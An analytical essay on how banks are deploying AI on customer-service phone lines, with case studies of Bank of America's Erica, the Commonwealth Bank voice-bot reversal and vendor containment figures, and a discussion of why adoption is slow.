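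The surveys are more useful for showing which calls will be difficult. In YouGov data from late 2024 to late 2025, about 78% of Americans preferred an app or website for everyday banking, while around two-thirds wanted a person for complaints and support. As easy requests move to apps, a growing share of callers have a problem, and these callers are the hardest for an AI to please.

### The queue

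None of these surveys asked people to choose between an AI now and a human in ten minutes, which is often the choice callers face. Strictly, the wait probably shouldn't count against human operators in the expert survey's comparison, because the bank decides how many of them to employ, but customers are unlikely to make that distinction.

Suppose callers wait ten minutes for an operator, who takes five minutes to handle the request. An AI answers at once and also takes five minutes, but when it fails, the caller has to join the queue and start again. If it fails one caller in five, the average call takes 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 minutes, compared with 15 with operators alone. The AI's average time is shorter as long as it fails fewer than two-thirds of callers.

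Annoyance probably doesn't follow the average time, though. On Taobao, the chats that the AI handled alone were much quicker but got worse ratings. In the example, four callers out of five save ten minutes, while the fifth spends twenty minutes on the phone and has to explain everything twice. That caller may also never try the AI again, since only 27% of customers told Gartner they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

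## What happened when banks put AI on the phone?

A bank can use AI on its phones and still be far from meeting the survey's definition, because the bank chooses how much of the operator's work to give the AI. Some banks have an assistant in their app, so customers with simple requests don't need to call. Others give operators an agent-assist tool that finds information during the call, or have a voice agent take the easy calls and pass on the rest. An AI that handled nearly every call alone would be closest to what the survey described, but no named bank seems to have published results for one.

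### Erica and EricaAssist

Bank of America's customers use Erica, an assistant in the bank's app. A different system, EricaAssist, helps the staff who answer the phone.

Bank of America started Erica about ten years ago, when it noticed that customers were still ringing to order a chequebook because they couldn't find the right page in the app. According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Erica has 20 million regular users and two million interactions a day. It works like the assistants of the 2010s, with more than 700 intents and no language model. Replacing a card is among the most common topics, so this older kind of software already helps with one of the survey's two examples. But customers have already logged in to the app, so Erica doesn't need the identity check that causes so much trouble for voice agents. If Erica can't help, it passes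 the login and a transcript to a human so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

It is unclear how the bank arrived at the 11,000 people in the headline. Two million interactions a day split among 11,000 people is about 180 each, but an operator taking five-minute calls could handle at most 96 in eight hours, so the average interaction must involve much less work than a phone call. In about 60% of cases the customer starts from a page of notices, such as a warning that spending is up this month, and few people would have phoned the bank about that.

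EricaAssist is used on phone calls, but a human still talks to the customer. It summarises why the customer is calling, gathers the relevant information and recommends what to do next. Bank of America (2026) said in July that more than 18,000 customer service staff used it and that it shortened the average call by nearly a minute. If calls used to take six minutes and now take five, 15,000 operators could do what 18,000 did before. An agent-assist tool can therefore reduce the number of operators a bank needs, even though it can't do an operator's job on its own.

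The bank is more careful with difficult subjects. Its wealth management staff have had to consult a six-page presentation on handling a dead client's account. American Banker reports that the bank was testing generative AI to answer their questions using the presentation, with a person approving the content.

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has also given its service staff AI tools that detect problems in customer feedback and help write replies. The Straits Times' *AI simplifies OCBC employees' customer service tasks, increases productivity* (2026) reports that calls have since fallen to a fifth of their earlier number. Fixing problems sooner would prevent some calls, but a fall that large probably has other causes too, such as customers moving to the bank's app.

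### The Commonwealth Bank reversal

The best-documented case of a bank trying to replace operators with voice AI is a small one at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender. In June 2025 the bank put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they wanted and sent them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said it was also automating simple queries so staff could concentrate on harder ones.

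In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The union complained in *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* that cheaper workers abroad were also replacing Australian staff.

The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But union members said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of hiding the true call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

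On 21 August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. It told the magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised to the workers. They could keep their jobs, move to others within the bank or take redundancy. The bank's statement was vague about what it had overlooked, but according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted that they hadn't properly considered that calls would keep rising for several months.

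Even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, that seems too few to justify the cuts. Microsoft, which has since built a new service platform with the bank, says the contact centre takes 50,000 phone calls a day, or 350,000 a week, so the bot would have removed about 0.6% of them. Information Age reports that the contact centre has 2,400 staff, which means about 146 calls per person per week. At that rate, 14 people could handle 2,000 calls. If only half of all calls reach a human, the figure is 27, still well below 45. These estimates are rough because the numbers come from different dates. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, since operators no longer had to find out what the caller wanted, but the bank based its public case on the number of calls.

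ITPro takes the episode as a warning to wait a few months before making anyone redundant. That seems right, but the reversal is weaker evidence about the AI. The bot could have worked as intended while calls rose for an unrelated reason. Neither side published how often the bot understood callers, how many problems it solved or what customers thought of it. The bank misjudged how many operators it would need, and its bot mostly sorted calls, which is a small part of an operator's job.

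### What the bank did next

CommBank kept AI on its phone lines. In April 2026, it said it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and lets them choose another channel (CommBank, 2026). It also said call centre waiting times had fallen by up to 40%. American Banker had already reported a 40% reduction in August 2025, when the bank credited its messaging app, so the voice bot probably contributed little to the drop.

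The Microsoft platform handles both calls and messages. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, says a central AI system works out what a customer wants and decides who or what should respond. A chatbot answers simple questions. A language model answers questions about the bank's public information after looking up the current text. Fraud disputes follow fixed steps, and customers who seem vulnerable go to a human, who receives a summary of the conversation so far. The bank therefore uses generative AI mainly where a mistake would do the least damage.

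The platform's best result is from May 2026, when customers resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions without leaving the messaging channel. This figure excludes phone calls, which appear to be most of the work. At 50,000 a day, calls would account for about 1.5 million of the platform's roughly two million monthly conversations. Microsoft lists voice bots among the extensions the platform was designed to support later, and a bank engineer calls chat and voice conversations "the next scaling challenge".

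The bank has kept cutting jobs, though mostly elsewhere. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit* says most of the 300 were in technology, and Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) covers another round of technology cuts.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also changed its mind about replacing people with AI. CallSphere's *Public AI Voice Case Studies in Finance 2026* repeats the claim that Klarna's AI did the work of 700 agents, but Information Age reports that the company later rehired some of its human customer service staff. Klarna's assistant mainly handled text chats, so both the claim and the rehiring are weak evidence about phone calls.

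### What the published figures count

Most other figures come from companies that have a commercial interest in the technology and usually don't name the bank. Kore.ai, which sells customer service AI, describes two banks in *Transforming Banking Service Experiences with AI-Powered Voice and Digital Assistance* and *Global Bank achieves 52% call containment, 70% reduced wait times*. Its competitor PolyAI describes one in *How a popular retail bank resolves 30% of calls*, and the consultancy Deloitte describes another. The table also includes the two figures that named banks have given for written messages.

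| Bank | Channel | Result | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US regional institution | Phone and digital | 86% containment | Kore.ai |
| Unnamed multinational based in New York | Phone | 52% containment, up from about 40% with an IVR menu | Kore.ai |
| Unnamed retail bank | Phone | 30% of calls resolved | PolyAI |
| Unnamed bank | Phone | Half of 5 million conversations resolved | Deloitte |
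| Bank of America, corporate clients | Chat | About 43% containment | The bank |
| Commonwealth Bank | Messaging | 84.6% of self-service interactions resolved in the channel | The bank |

The 86% figure is the closest any of these banks comes to an AI that handles most calls alone. The institution receives more than a million calls a year, and the AI has handled over 2.6 million sessions and 5 million minutes of speech. If all sessions were phone calls, they lasted just under two minutes on average. That is enough time to check a balance or activate a card, but hardly enough to sort out three lost cards and a disputed payment.

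At the New York bank, the AI's containment rate was only 12 points higher than the old menu's. The AI was set up to send some callers to the website or to chat, and those callers presumably count as contained even if they had called because the website confused them.

The voice assistant at Deloitte's bank handled 1.1 million calls in ten months, while the bank had expected it to handle 800,000 over five years. That volume may mean that the assistant was useful, or only that callers had to go through it first.

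Banks in South Korea have begun to link calls to the customer's phone screen. The newspaper Electronic Times (2026) describes systems that bring up the page a caller needs while they are still talking. This would make the survey's website example much easier, because the AI could show callers the right page instead of describing where to find it.

None of these accounts compares the AI's satisfaction scores or complaints with those of human operators on similar calls. Containment is a poor substitute because many "contained" customers ring back later, try another channel or give up, according to Zingly, another company that sells to banks.

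Suppose 100 customers ring a bank. The AI solves the problem for 60 of them and passes 14 to an operator, while the other 26 hang up without a solution. The containment rate is 86% because 86 callers never reached a human, but the AI's resolution rate is only 60%. Now suppose those 26 customers ring again the next day and hang up again without a solution. Of the 126 calls the bank has received, 112 ended without reaching a human, so containment has risen to 89% even though the AI has solved no more problems.

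A second bank's AI also solves 60 problems, but it passes the other 40 callers straight to operators. The bank's containment rate is 60%, and all its callers get their problems solved. So a bank that rewards its managers or its supplier for high containment may end up with worse service.

### Call centre jobs

If AI were doing most of the operators' work, call center employment should eventually fall. Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), a report by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. But the Philippine industry added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, according to figures from its trade association reported in the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

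Both can be true, because companies in rich countries send calls to the Philippines. When a bank moves 100 jobs from Sydney to Manila, Philippine employment rises whether or not AI has improved. Neither figure is specific to banking. Revelio's covers call centres in general, including those of airlines and phone companies, and the Philippine figure also includes firms that do other office work for clients abroad.

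The figures also don't measure how well AI handles a call. A bank might cut operators because its AI is excellent, because its customers have moved to the app, or because it accepts worse service to save money. It might also hire more operators while its AI improves, if calls rise quickly enough. A fall of 5.3% makes it unlikely that AI had taken over most call centre work by October 2026, but employers can take years to adopt technology that is already feasible.

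### Why banks might wait

Banks have a strong incentive to automate calls. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* says investments in voice bots and tools for staff promise to cut costs by 30% to 45%, but also warns of a reckoning over the expected gains. Weak AI is an obvious explanation for slow adoption despite these potential savings, but there are several others.

One obstacle is the state of banks' own computer systems. A voice agent that understands a lost-card call perfectly still can't replace the card without access to the system that issues cards. At many banks, that system has its own old software and names for things. A former executive at a large US regional bank told Deloitte that just agreeing on a single set of categories could take years. An analyst quoted by American Banker guessed that Bank of America had spent hundreds of millions of dollars connecting its data to Erica. Much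 of that work would be necessary however good the AI was. It is unclear whether the year that the survey allows a lab includes the time needed to sort out a bank's records.

Banks also worry about being responsible for wrong answers. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, said Erica didn't use a large language model because 98% accuracy was not good enough. At the Commonwealth Bank's 50,000 calls a day, a 2% error rate would mean 1,000 callers a day getting a wrong answer. Bank of America did rebuild Erica's platform in 2025 to suit newer models, according to Fortune (2026), and it has added generative AI to EricaAssist, where an employee can catch a mistake before the customer hears it.

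A bank that allows almost no errors sets a higher standard than the survey did, since human operators also make mistakes. The stricter standard makes some sense, because a software fault could affect every similar call until somebody notices, while one operator's misunderstanding affects only that operator's calls. But a more accurate system would reduce the bank's liability, so liability isn't entirely separate from the problem of weak AI.

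Commonwealth Bank is more relaxed about using AI when errors do it little harm. Its *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes bots, supplied by Apate.ai, that hold long conversations with scammers to gather intelligence and, presumably, to annoy them.

Even ordinary calls carry a risk of fraud. A thief who persuades a bank to send a replacement card to a new address can use it before the owner notices. Human operators face this risk too, but a voice agent can take thousands of calls at once, so a trick that works on it could do a lot of damage quickly. Banks also have to handle calls made by AI. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot now calls businesses for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls. A bank that receives one has to decide whether the software has the customer's permission. The Commonwealth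 Bank says in its report that it may restrict outside agents where it sees a material risk.

Telling callers that they are talking to an AI and letting them speak to a human instead both limit how many calls the AI can take, whether the law requires these measures or a bank chooses them. Bank of America's chat assistant for corporate clients begins by saying that it is not a live person, because the bank's lawyers asked for that. The Commonwealth Bank also lets callers decline the AI. If 30% of callers did so, the AI could handle at most 70% of calls, even if it were better than every human operator.
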